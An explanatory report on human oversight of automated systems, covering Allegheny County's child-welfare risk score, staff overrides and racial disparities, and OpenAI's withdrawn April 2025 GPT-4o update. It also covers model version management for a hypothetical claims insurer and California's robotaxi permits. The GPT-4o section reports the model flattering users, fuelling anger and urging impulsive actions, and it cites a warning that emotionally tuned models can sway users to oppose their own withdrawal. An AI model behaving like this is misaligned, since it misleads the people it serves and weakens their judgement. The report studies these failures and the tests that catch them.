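Many organisations, including hospitals that use sepsis alerts, rely on staff to catch their software's mistakes, but few have checked whether staff do. Some of the best evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Its child-welfare office has used a risk score since August 2016 to help decide which reports about children to investigate. For a time, an undetected fault caused the software to display some wrong scores.

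### What the score predicts and who sees it

When someone calls the county's hotline about a child, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. State law requires an investigation for some allegations, such as physical or sexual abuse. For others, such as neglect, truancy or drug use by parents, staff have a choice. Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024) reports that this second group has made up about 82% of referrals since the county introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which can affect decisions only for this group.

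*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version worked. The software used county records about everyone named in the referral, including earlier contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would remove a child from home, and another the chance that someone would report the child again. The software converted each estimate into a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw the highest score for any child in the referral.

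If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the software labelled the referral a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, staff could still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approved. A screener who wanted to investigate a family with a low score did not need approval.

A second version followed in December 2018. Allegheny County (2019) describes the predicted outcome as a later foster care placement, whereas the county's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls it the likelihood of "harm" within two years. The older description is more exact, because the tool predicts placement, which is a decision by the authorities and only a proxy for harm. Some children suffer harm that nobody reports, and families whom the authorities already watch closely are more likely to lose a child to foster care.

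According to the current page, call screeners and their supervisors use the tool. Families and their lawyers are not allowed to see the scores, according to an Associated Press investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, so they cannot point out a wrong one. In April 2026 the advocacy group NCCPR (2026), a critic of such software, reported that a federal judge had refused to dismiss a suit by a disabled couple who say the agency took their child because of their disabilities. The defendants are all people, but NCCPR expects the AFST to come up in the case if it does not settle.

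### When the software displayed wrong scores

The fault made the live database queries return zeros for some inputs that should have had other values. A few inputs also changed for ordinary reasons, for example when a different adult turned out to be the alleged perpetrator. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the score staff saw with the score the model would have given with the right inputs. The two were usually the same or close, but in some cases they differed enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

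The researchers studied 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. They left out families whom staff had to investigate by law, families already under investigation, and the 7.5% of referrals without a score. Staff investigated around 45% of referrals both before and after the tool was introduced, probably because the office was already investigating as many families as it could. But among referrals that would have received the mandatory label if scored correctly, the share that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

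Staff took the score into account but sometimes overruled it. They decided not to investigate 34% of the referrals that carried the mandatory label on screen, and 43% of those that carried it by mistake.

Screeners were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher for investigation, and about 30% of the rest. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the first group and only 15% of the second, so the screeners seem to have had good reasons. For scores that were too high, the researchers found a clear pattern only at the top of the scale.

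Two features of the study limit how far the result extends. First, a "wrong" score was one that differed from what the model should have produced, and staff could still look up the correct records in the county's data system. The study therefore tested whether they would notice a score that did not fit the records, but not whether they would notice a model that had the right records and still misjudged a family, which is closer to what happened with the health score that predicted cost. Second, the staff had learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

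The follow-up figures are also limited because only an investigation can lead to an open case. When staff overruled a high score, nobody visited the family to see whether staff were right. The figures therefore cannot show how many children staff left at risk by overruling high scores, though they can show that staff found real problems in families with low scores.

### The racial gap with and without staff

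Staff who can overrule a score can also do so unfairly. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions staff made with those the AFST would have made alone. Shortly before the paper was presented, the county warned the researchers about errors in their data, including an identification number that could refer to more than one child. They repeated the analysis with new data and published the results as *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

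The corrected analysis covers 35,697 children reported between August 2016 and May 2018 in cases where staff could decide whether to investigate. To model the tool acting alone, the analysis assumes that the county would have investigated every child in the high-risk group.

| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
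| The tool on its own | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that staff reduced the tool's racial disparity by 10.8 points, but this is a comparison with a policy the county never adopted. The gap that families actually experienced was almost the same before and after the county introduced the tool.

The comparison also slightly overstates how much staff reduced the disparity. Following the tool alone would have led to investigations of about 59% of these Black and white children, while staff investigated about 47%, and a higher investigation rate leaves room for a larger gap in percentage points. Ratios are less sensitive to this, and they show that staff discretion still reduced the disparity, but less dramatically. The rate for Black children would have been 1.36 times the rate for white children under the tool alone, and was 1.16 times under staff with the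 tool.

This may be partly because staff ignored old records that raised the score. One worker, quoted in GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), said that a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". A model that counts convictions and past contacts cannot discount old ones unless its developers have designed it to.

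The correction reversed another result. In the original analysis, the tool's decisions were accurate for 51.0% of children and the staff's for 46.5%. The corrected figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the staff, and the researchers now say they cannot tell which was more accurate. Their measure of accuracy was also weak. It counted a decision as accurate if it matched what later happened to the child, but the decision itself affects what happens. A child whom nobody investigates is less likely to enter foster care, which makes the choice not to investigate look correct.

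Other researchers are more positive about the tool's effect on racial gaps. In an evaluation that the county commissioned and summarised, Stanford University researchers compared the period before the tool with the period from October 2019 to March 2021. After adjusting for differences between children, they estimated that the racial gap had shrunk by 32% for investigations, 92% for opened cases and 100% for removals from home, though only the result for opened cases was statistically significant. Rittenhouse (2026) also found smaller gaps in screening and removals.

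These results fit the table less well than they seem to, because they come from adjusted comparisons and, in Stanford's case, a later period that included the pandemic and several policy changes. Case openings fell by 20% for referrals where staff used the score, but also by 18.4% for referrals where they didn't because the law required an investigation. The county therefore attributes the results to the tool "and surrounding policy and practice changes".

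### A trial that gave some teams the score

A randomised trial can separate the effect of the score from the effects of everything else that changes at the same time. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports such a trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The tool used family records to predict removal to foster care within two years, and gave a score from 1 to 20. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to discuss new reports. They looked up the score only after one member had read the caller's allegation aloud.

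In a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children, the software showed no score for about half of the families, chosen at random. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it, though nobody required them to use it.

The researchers measured harm using statewide hospital records. They combined six kinds of visit, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and drug-related cases, into an index. These records largely solve the problem of missing outcomes in Allegheny County, because hospitals record a child's visit whether or not anyone investigated the family.

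Children whose teams could see the score had a harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower than the other children (P = 0.046). They also had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17, but this result was less certain (P = 0.068). The index is a proxy, since most injuries have nothing to do with abuse. The results also call for some caution because they come from a single trial and both P-values are close to 0.05.

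The score seems to have helped in an unexpected way, by improving teams' choices among families with similar scores. Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. But the children they decided not to investigate went on to suffer less harm than equivalent children in the control group, by 0.06 standard deviations, and investigators found injuries more often in the children they did visit. Meeting notes show that teams with the score talked more about who had custody, who else lived in the home and what had changed recently, which may explain their better choices. Grimon and Mills think that the score saved teams some of the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation.

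The outcomes of children with a score of 20 whom staff had not investigated bear on Allegheny's mandatory label. In the control group, these children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see the score, the figure was about 0.1. Forcing those teams to investigate every child with a score of 20 would therefore have added little, because they were already finding most of the children in danger.

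The researchers could not test the tool on its own, because the law requires investigations in some cases whatever the score. They estimated its results using assumptions that favoured it. Staff who had the score still did slightly better than the tool alone, although the difference could be due to chance. Relying on the tool alone would also have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children.

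The evidence on race is weaker. When teams did not have the score, the investigation rate for Black children with below-average scores was 60 percentage points higher than for similar children, but the rates were about the same when teams had it. The sample included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The county's summary of the Stanford evaluation lists the trial's effect on hospitalisation disparities as statistically significant. Grimon and Mills have since found an error in how a statistics program handled their earlier joint test, and now describe these reductions in disparities as statistically indistinguishable from zero.

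### Experiments in which reviewers followed the machine

In other settings, reviewers have done much worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the European Union's own institutions, collected many examples in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). The report rejects twelve common assumptions about review, including that automation leaves human judgement unaffected.

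Its clearest evidence on that point is a mammography experiment from 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms while software suggested how suspicious each one looked. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. This is a clear case of automation bias, because the radiologists could have judged the images for themselves.

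Explanations, which people often propose as a remedy, do not necessarily help, because a plausible reason can make a wrong answer more convincing. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians, wrong recommendations for antidepressants led to worse choices when they came with short, simple explanations.

Reviewers may also notice a problem and leave it alone. In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported a study of 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received advice from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that was not. They were no more likely to follow fair advice than unfair advice, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A better display would not fix this, because the reviewers were doing what they thought their employers wanted.

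According to the report, a person and a machine together also do not always do better than either alone, because the result depends on what each contributes. Grimon and Mills cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which suggests that combinations work best when people have knowledge of the task that the software lacks, and know where their advantage lies. This is consistent with the results from the two counties, where staff had heard an allegation that was not part of the software's input, and with the mammography result, where the person and the software worked from the same image.

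More broadly, having a reviewer may make a bad system look acceptable. The EDPS, citing Ben Green's 2022 critique of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms, warns that organisations may test their software less if they expect staff to catch its errors, and can then blame staff for the errors they miss. The EDPS report's examples were chosen to show failure, so they can't be used to estimate how often review fails. They do show that organisations that add a reviewer still need to measure what the reviewer achieves.

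### How review can add errors

The measurement starts from the fact that reviewers can make right decisions wrong as well as wrong decisions right. Let e be the system's error rate, h the chance that a reviewer overrides a wrong output, and f the chance that a reviewer overrides a right one. For a yes/no decision, an override always turns a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse. Two sets of errors remain, the ones the reviewer missed and the ones the reviewer introduced:

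error rate after review = e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong, an error rate of 5%. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors corrects 20 and leaves 30. If the reviewer also overrides 5% of the 950 right decisions, that adds 47.5 errors. The total is then 77.5, or 7.75%, which is higher than the 5% without a reviewer. If the reviewer overrides only 1% of the right decisions, that adds 9.5 errors, and the error rate falls to 3.95%.

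Review lowers the error rate when eh is greater than (1 − e)f, that is, when more than half of the overrides are right. In the example, f has to stay below 2.1%. Even a reviewer who caught every error would have to keep f below 5.3%. The limit falls as the system improves. With an error rate of 1% and h still at 40%, it is 0.4%. A reviewer who reduced errors in an early version may therefore add them after an upgrade, even if h and f stay the same.

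The formula treats all errors as equally bad. If failing to investigate a child in danger is ten times as bad as investigating a family needlessly, overruling low scores is worthwhile when more than one in eleven of those overrides is right, while overruling high scores is worthwhile only when more than ten in eleven are. This is a reasonable argument for Allegheny's one-way rule, which required a supervisor's approval only for overruling high scores. But the choice of ten is a moral judgement, and families who have been investigated might choose a smaller number.

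Requiring a supervisor to approve overrides helps if the supervisor can tell good overrides from bad ones. Starting from h = 40% and f = 5%, suppose a supervisor approves 90% of the right overrides and 20% of the wrong ones. h falls to 36% and f to 1%, which lowers the error rate from 7.75% to 4.15%. Approving every override would leave the rate at 7.75%, while refusing them all would return it to the system's own 5%.

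When the formula is applied to Allegheny's faulty labels, the result depends on how an error is defined. Staff overruled 43% of the mistaken labels, so h is 43%. If a fifth of the labels were mistaken, which is only a guess, f would be about 32%, and review would have raised the share of decisions that disagreed with the correct label from 20% to 37%. Staff did badly by that standard, but the correct label was only a forecast from old records, and they were trying to decide whether a family needed a visit. Anyone who uses the formula has to measure errors against the purpose of the decision, because measuring them against the system's intended output counts every justified disagreement as a mistake.

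### What reviewers need

A reviewer can raise h without also raising f only by knowing something that the software does not. In Allegheny County, staff had the caller's account and the original records. In Colorado, the designers left the current allegation out of the score, partly for practical reasons and partly to remind staff that their own work mattered. A reviewer who sees only the score and a summary of the inputs has little basis for disagreeing, because the software has already used the same evidence.

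Using that knowledge takes time. In Colorado, the score's benefit appeared almost entirely in complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for 15 minutes or more. According to EDPS, social media moderators have to judge a flagged post within seconds. People who help driverless cars remotely (covered in a later section) can face similar pressure.

Reviewers also need the authority to disagree, in practice as well as on paper. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could change the category, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

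Advisers are blamed for a mistake if they change a category and turn out to be wrong, but not if they accept a wrong category from the software. Under those conditions, a cautious employee will accept nearly everything, even with good information and plenty of time. Performance targets that reward the number of cases closed can have the same effect, because agreeing is quicker than disagreeing.

Nobody has tested these conditions one at a time in a child-welfare office. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several of them as likely reasons for their results but could not vary any of them to check. EDPS turns similar conditions into a list of practical measures, which the later section on rules covers along with the legal duties.

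### How to test whether overrides work

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect and the least informative. An audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Automation bias could produce that rate, but so could perfect review of a system that is right 95% of the time.

The formula shows that reviewers with the same override rate can lower or raise the error rate. If 5% of the system's decisions are wrong, a reviewer who overrides 40% of the wrong decisions (h) and 1% of the right ones (f) overrides 2.95% of all decisions and reduces errors to 3.95%. A reviewer who catches no errors but overrides 3.1% of the right decisions has the same override rate and increases errors to 7.95%. A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating, as is a reviewer who almost never disagrees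 with the system.

Later outcomes are more informative if the organisation can get them for every case, including those where staff decided to do nothing. Colorado's hospital records did this fairly well. New reports to the hotline were a weaker measure because they depend on who happens to be watching the child. The trial found no clear change in them. An agency without independent records would need to check a random sample of the families that staff had ruled out, which would subject some who had done nothing wrong to intrusive visits.

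An easier check is to have staff record a decision before they see the score and a final one afterwards. Comparing the two shows how often the score changes people's minds, and later outcomes can show whether it changed them for the better. EDPS notes that some radiology departments encourage doctors to make their own judgement first, which may also reduce automation bias.

Planted errors measure h directly. Security staff who watch X-ray screens already use a version of this called Threat Image Projection. The software inserts pictures of fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the operator whether they caught each one. This also keeps people alert when real threats are rare, which matters because reviewers' attention fades when a system seldom fails, as the EDPS warns.

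A child-welfare office could not safely plant wrong scores in live cases, since a false low score might leave a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised trial of wrong scores would be unethical, which is why an accidental fault was so valuable. The office could use closed or invented cases instead, though staff may be more careful when they suspect a test. About 90 planted errors would be enough to estimate an h of 40% to within ten percentage points. The office would also need correctly scored cases to estimate f, and far more of them. If staff wrongly overrode five of 500 such cases (1%), the office still could not be confident that the true rate was below the 2.1% at which review starts to do harm.

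## A GPT-4o update: a release that passed its tests and was withdrawn

GPT-4o is a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in May 2024 for its ChatGPT service. It isn't a decision system itself, but organisations build decision systems on models like it, for example by sending the model an insurance claim with instructions for sorting it. The supplier can change the model, and after that all the organisation's earlier measurements, including how well its staff catch errors, describe a system it no longer runs. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that had done well in its tests, and started to withdraw it three days later.

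### How the training rewarded approval

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains an update partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and OpenAI chooses how much weight each one gets.

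The April update combined several changes that OpenAI intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are a proxy label for the quality of an answer, since they record only whether the user liked it at the time. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But someone with a weak business plan may rate praise above criticism, and nobody corrects the rating if the business fails a year later.

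A simplified reward shows how this can favour flattery:

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

Suppose an answer's score is a weighted average of its quality and the user's approval, with weight w on approval. A frank answer has a quality of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5, and a flattering one has 0.6 and 0.8. The frank answer wins if w = 0, and still wins by 0.695 to 0.670 if w is raised to 0.35. Now suppose another change, such as better memory, lets the model fit its praise to the user and raises the flattering answer's approval to 0.9. The flattering answer then wins by 0.705 to 0.695 at w = 0.35, but would still lose at w = 0, so it takes both changes to make it win. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate OpenAI's explanation that changes which had looked beneficial individually may have tipped the balance when combined.

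### Tests that did not measure flattery

Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. It also ran safety evaluations, mostly about malicious users. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage with other users'. The offline results were generally good, and the users who got the new version seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back each day, according to four employees quoted in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

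None of these tests measured sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, so a sycophantic model could pass them all. The A/B test was misleading because it counted the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded. A larger test would have measured that approval more precisely without detecting the problem. The 3/n rule from the opening section wouldn't have helped either, since it counts only failures that somebody recognises. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no test for it. Its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out.

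OpenAI also had experienced staff try the model by hand, and some of them said it felt slightly off. By the company's account, they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. But the newspaper's sources say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected to over-the-top validation and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. It is hard to say which version is more accurate, because the sources are anonymous and OpenAI had a reason to play down warnings it had ignored.

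OpenAI launched the update because user signals were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It could have delayed the launch for a week or two and written a test for whatever was bothering the testers. Still, the decision is understandable, since the numbers were good and the objection was a few colleagues' unease.

### From launch to rollback

OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
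|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night changed its standing instructions (the system prompt) as a quick partial remedy |
| Monday 28 April | Started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

Users had complained straight away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). The company itself described more serious behaviour, including fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Complaints were probably a poor guide to this behaviour, because users have little reason to complain when the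 chatbot has just endorsed their anger.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem, because it restored a version from late March that was itself one of "the last couple of" updates Altman had said were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Organisations that rely on rollback face the same difficulty whenever a fault and a useful improvement arrived in the same version.

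### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI could establish from its own records what it had changed, which tests it had run and when it reversed the update, but its explanation of the cause is an inference. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's short first account, said without qualification that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The second, more cautious account offered an "early assessment" that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and said that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

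Training the same update without the ratings signal, and counting how often each version flatters, would test the explanation directly. Neither account reports such an experiment or gives any figure for how common sycophantic answers were before or after the update. If the March version was already too sycophantic, a signal that OpenAI introduced in April can't be the whole cause, although earlier versions may have used ratings in some other way. The explanation is still plausible, and adding a test for sycophancy makes sense whatever the cause was.

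### Fixing the version

An organisation that builds on a supplier's model can protect itself first by choosing a fixed version. Developers who use OpenAI's models through its API, an interface that lets one program call another, can ask for either a snapshot or an alias. OpenAI describes a snapshot as a way to lock in one version of a model. An alias is a name that the supplier can point at a different version at any time. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that the company updated the alias "chat-latest" four times between 24 June and 24 November 2026. OpenAI recommends other models for production use. A company that sorted claims with chat-latest despite this advice would have changed models four times in five months without changing its own software.

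The supplier and the customer may also disagree about what counts as a change. A copy of OpenAI's API reference on Apidog classifies differences in behaviour between snapshots as backwards-compatible. They are compatible in the sense that the customer's software will still run, but it may get different answers to the same questions, so the reference advises developers to use fixed versions and run their own tests.

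Even when a model's name stays fixed, the behaviour users get can change. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired a bug that had degraded image understanding in two models it had released three days earlier, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch a sensitive conversation to a different model from the one the user had selected.

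Fixed versions also expire. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave three months' notice that the remaining GPT-4o snapshots listed on its deprecations page would stop working on 14 January 2027. On the same page, however, it promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Wu notes that OpenAI offered the later ChatGPT versions of GPT-4o only through an alias, which it removed in February 2026, so customers using those versions had no snapshot to keep.

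### A claims-triage system changes models

Suppose an insurer receives 2,000 claims a week. A language model reads each one and either sends it for payment or refers it to an adjuster. A tenth of the claims need an adjuster. The insurer uses a fixed version of the model, which the supplier announces it will withdraw in three months. The supplier recommends a newer model.

The insurer starts by repeating its tests. It keeps 1,000 past claims for which its adjusters have agreed on the right decision, and it runs both models on all of them. (These figures are invented too.)

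| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred, of 500 claims that need an adjuster | 420 | 395 |
| Correctly sent for payment, of 500 that don't | 400 | 440 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 820 | 835 |

The new model makes more correct decisions, so it would pass a test of overall accuracy. In an ordinary week it would make 216 needless referrals instead of 360, but it would wrongly pay 42 claims instead of 32. If a wrongly paid claim costs $2,000 on average and a needless referral costs $50, the change would add $20,000 a week in wrong payments and save $7,200 in referrals.

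To rule out chance, the insurer looks at the claims on which the models disagree. Among the 500 that need an adjuster, only the old model refers 40, and only the new one refers 15. If the models were equally good at spotting such claims, these 55 disagreements should split about evenly, and the distance from an even split is

z = (40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) = 3.4

standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. OpenAI advises customers to compare models on "representative requests". That is sensible for costs and speed, but 1,000 representative claims would include only about 100 that need an adjuster. The split would then be around eight to three, which proves very little. It is better to include extra examples of the cases where errors are most expensive, and to adjust for the real mix afterwards.

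The staff read the 40 claims and find that many contain a confident sentence such as "your agent has already confirmed that this is covered", which the new model tends to accept. Sycophancy might take this form in a claims system, as excessive agreement with whoever wrote the text. To measure it, the insurer can write 200 pairs of claims, give both claims in each pair the same facts, and add such a sentence to one of them. If the sentence changes the recommendation in 6 pairs with the old model and 30 with the new one, the insurer has found a fault that did not show in its accuracy score.

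The insurer rewrites the instructions so that the model treats such statements as something to verify, then tests it again on held-out claims. Suppose the new model refers 85% of the claims that need an adjuster and still refers 12% of the others. The insurer then requires every later update to pass the paired test, with a limit it sets in advance. Makers of medical software can sometimes get planned changes approved beforehand, as the later section on rules explains, but this insurer has to set its own conditions.

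The next step is gradual release, which means moving cases to the new version in stages. The insurer could first run the new model as a silent trial, then send it 5% of claims, then 25%, then all of them, picking the claims at random so that it can compare the two models fairly. Each stage has to last long enough for bad results to appear. OpenAI released its update to all users in about two days and then needed two more to conclude that something was wrong.

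During the release, the insurer can use automatic rollback, in which software compares a live figure with a limit and, if the figure crosses it, returns cases to the old version without waiting for a meeting. The new model should refer 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 12% = 19.3% of claims. At the 25% stage it handles 500 claims a week, so the three-sigma limits of a control chart are about 14.0% and 24.6%. A fault that stopped the model from reading attached documents might well push the share of claims it refers outside those limits.

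If the original fault returned, the overall referral rate would barely change. A fall in the share of claims correctly referred from 85% back to 79% would lower the overall rate only from 19.3% to 18.7%. The insurer could catch this only by having adjusters check some of the paid claims, and they would find about one mistake in every 40 they checked. Repeating the tests beforehand is much cheaper. A rollback triggered by falling user ratings would probably have had the same weakness in April, leaving the GPT-4o update in place because users rated it highly.

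Rollback also depends on version control. The insurer should store the model version, instructions and settings as one unit, because instructions written for the new model may work badly with the old one. It should record which combination handled each claim, so that it can reopen the affected claims after a fault. It should also keep its test claims in its own files, because OpenAI is closing its Evals tool, which customers used for this kind of testing, on 30 November 2026. The insurer should finish moving to the new model some weeks before the old one closes, so that it can still roll back if something goes wrong.

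### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. It admitted that it hadn't announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and promised to announce even small updates, along with their known limitations. These commitments are sensible, but they leave OpenAI to judge whether it has kept them.

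In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused internal use of a model built for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its pre-release evaluations had missed. It restored limited access, with monitoring, after building new evaluations and strengthening its safeguards.

Newer models seem less eager to validate users, though the comparisons that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report are about mental health and do not measure flattery directly. In October 2025, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model, was better at detecting mental-health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a significant improvement in simulated crises but weaker responses to people who felt addicted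 to chatbots.

The pressure that produced the April update remains. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### The cost of taking GPT-4o away

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested, and within days OpenAI had to bring the model back for paying subscribers. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an emotional attachment to it. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". Many also objected to having no choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts using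 a protest hashtag, so the percentages are a poor guide to ChatGPT's users in general, but the posts show the kinds of harm a withdrawal can cause.

The users' attachment is harder to weigh. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal. On that view, the protest is partly a symptom of the problem OpenAI was trying to fix. That explanation fits less well for people who had built working routines around the model. They would have had a fair complaint about the lack of notice even if GPT-5 had been better at everything.

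OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. Altman had earlier assured users of ample notice, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). OpenAI (2026) partly justified the decision by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that share was of all users, it understates demand, because free users could not choose the model. By then OpenAI had responded to the protest by letting users adjust the warmth and tone of newer models. Some users were still trying to build their own replacements, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (2026).

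Business customers kept access to GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 in custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that an organisation sets up for a particular task. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that custom GPTs on retired models move automatically to the closest newer one. This keeps the tool running, but an office that sorted claims with a custom GPT and missed the announcement would have started making decisions with a model it had never tested.

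## Robotaxis: staged permits, remote help and stopping a fleet

A robotaxi is a taxi that software drives with nobody at the wheel. The insurer in the previous example could reopen a claim its model had wrongly paid, and Colorado's social workers could discuss a family for 15 minutes before deciding whether to follow a score, but neither is possible for a car in traffic. Two companies show what can replace human review. Cruise, a General Motors (GM) company, lost its California permits in 2023. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was still driving on California's city streets in November 2026, but the state had barred it from freeways.

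### What takes the place of review

Relying on remote employees to react to hazards isn't practical. If an employee needed two seconds to notice a hazard, decide and send a command, the car would travel about 73 feet in that time at 25 miles an hour, and about 190 feet at 65. Reviewing every drive afterwards isn't practical either. According to EVwire, Waymo's cars cover more than 4 million miles a week. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 200,000 hours of driving, and watching the recordings would take 5,000 full-time employees.

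Companies and regulators limit where, when and in what weather robotaxis may drive. When the software cannot determine what to do, it can send a question to an employee, which the industry calls remote assistance. If the car cannot safely continue, it performs a fallback manoeuvre, usually stopping or pulling over. The company can also change the software in the whole fleet at once, and a regulator can suspend the company's permit.

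Remote assistance is different from remote driving, in which a person steers the car from a distance. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) sets training requirements for both jobs in its deployment rules. Remote assistance is the only one of these controls that usually involves a person in an individual decision, and it works only when the car has time to wait for an answer.

### California's permit stages

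Under rules that California's DMV approved in April 2026, a company must test its cars with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy them. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) reports that light vehicles need 50,000 miles of testing at each phase and heavy ones 500,000. The company must also submit a "structured safety case", an evidence-based argument that its hardware, software and operations are safe.

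A robotaxi service also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). In November 2025 the DMV expanded the area where Waymo could operate, but CBS News reported that the company still needed the CPUC's approval to start in San Diego. Few companies reach that stage. In a paper, the California Assembly Transportation Committee counts 36 companies with a permit to test with a driver and six that have received a permit to test without a driver.

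Meeting the mileage requirement is weak evidence of safety. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American average for human drivers at about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without a crash would leave an upper limit of 60 per million, nearly 30 times that average. A car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have about a one in three chance of completing 50,000 miles without a crash. Ruling out a rate above the human average takes about 1.4 million crash-free miles. The regulator therefore has to rely mostly on the safety case, which the company applying for the permit writes.

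The 2026 rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions after deployment, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the company has 72 hours to respond.

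### The collision of 2 October 2023

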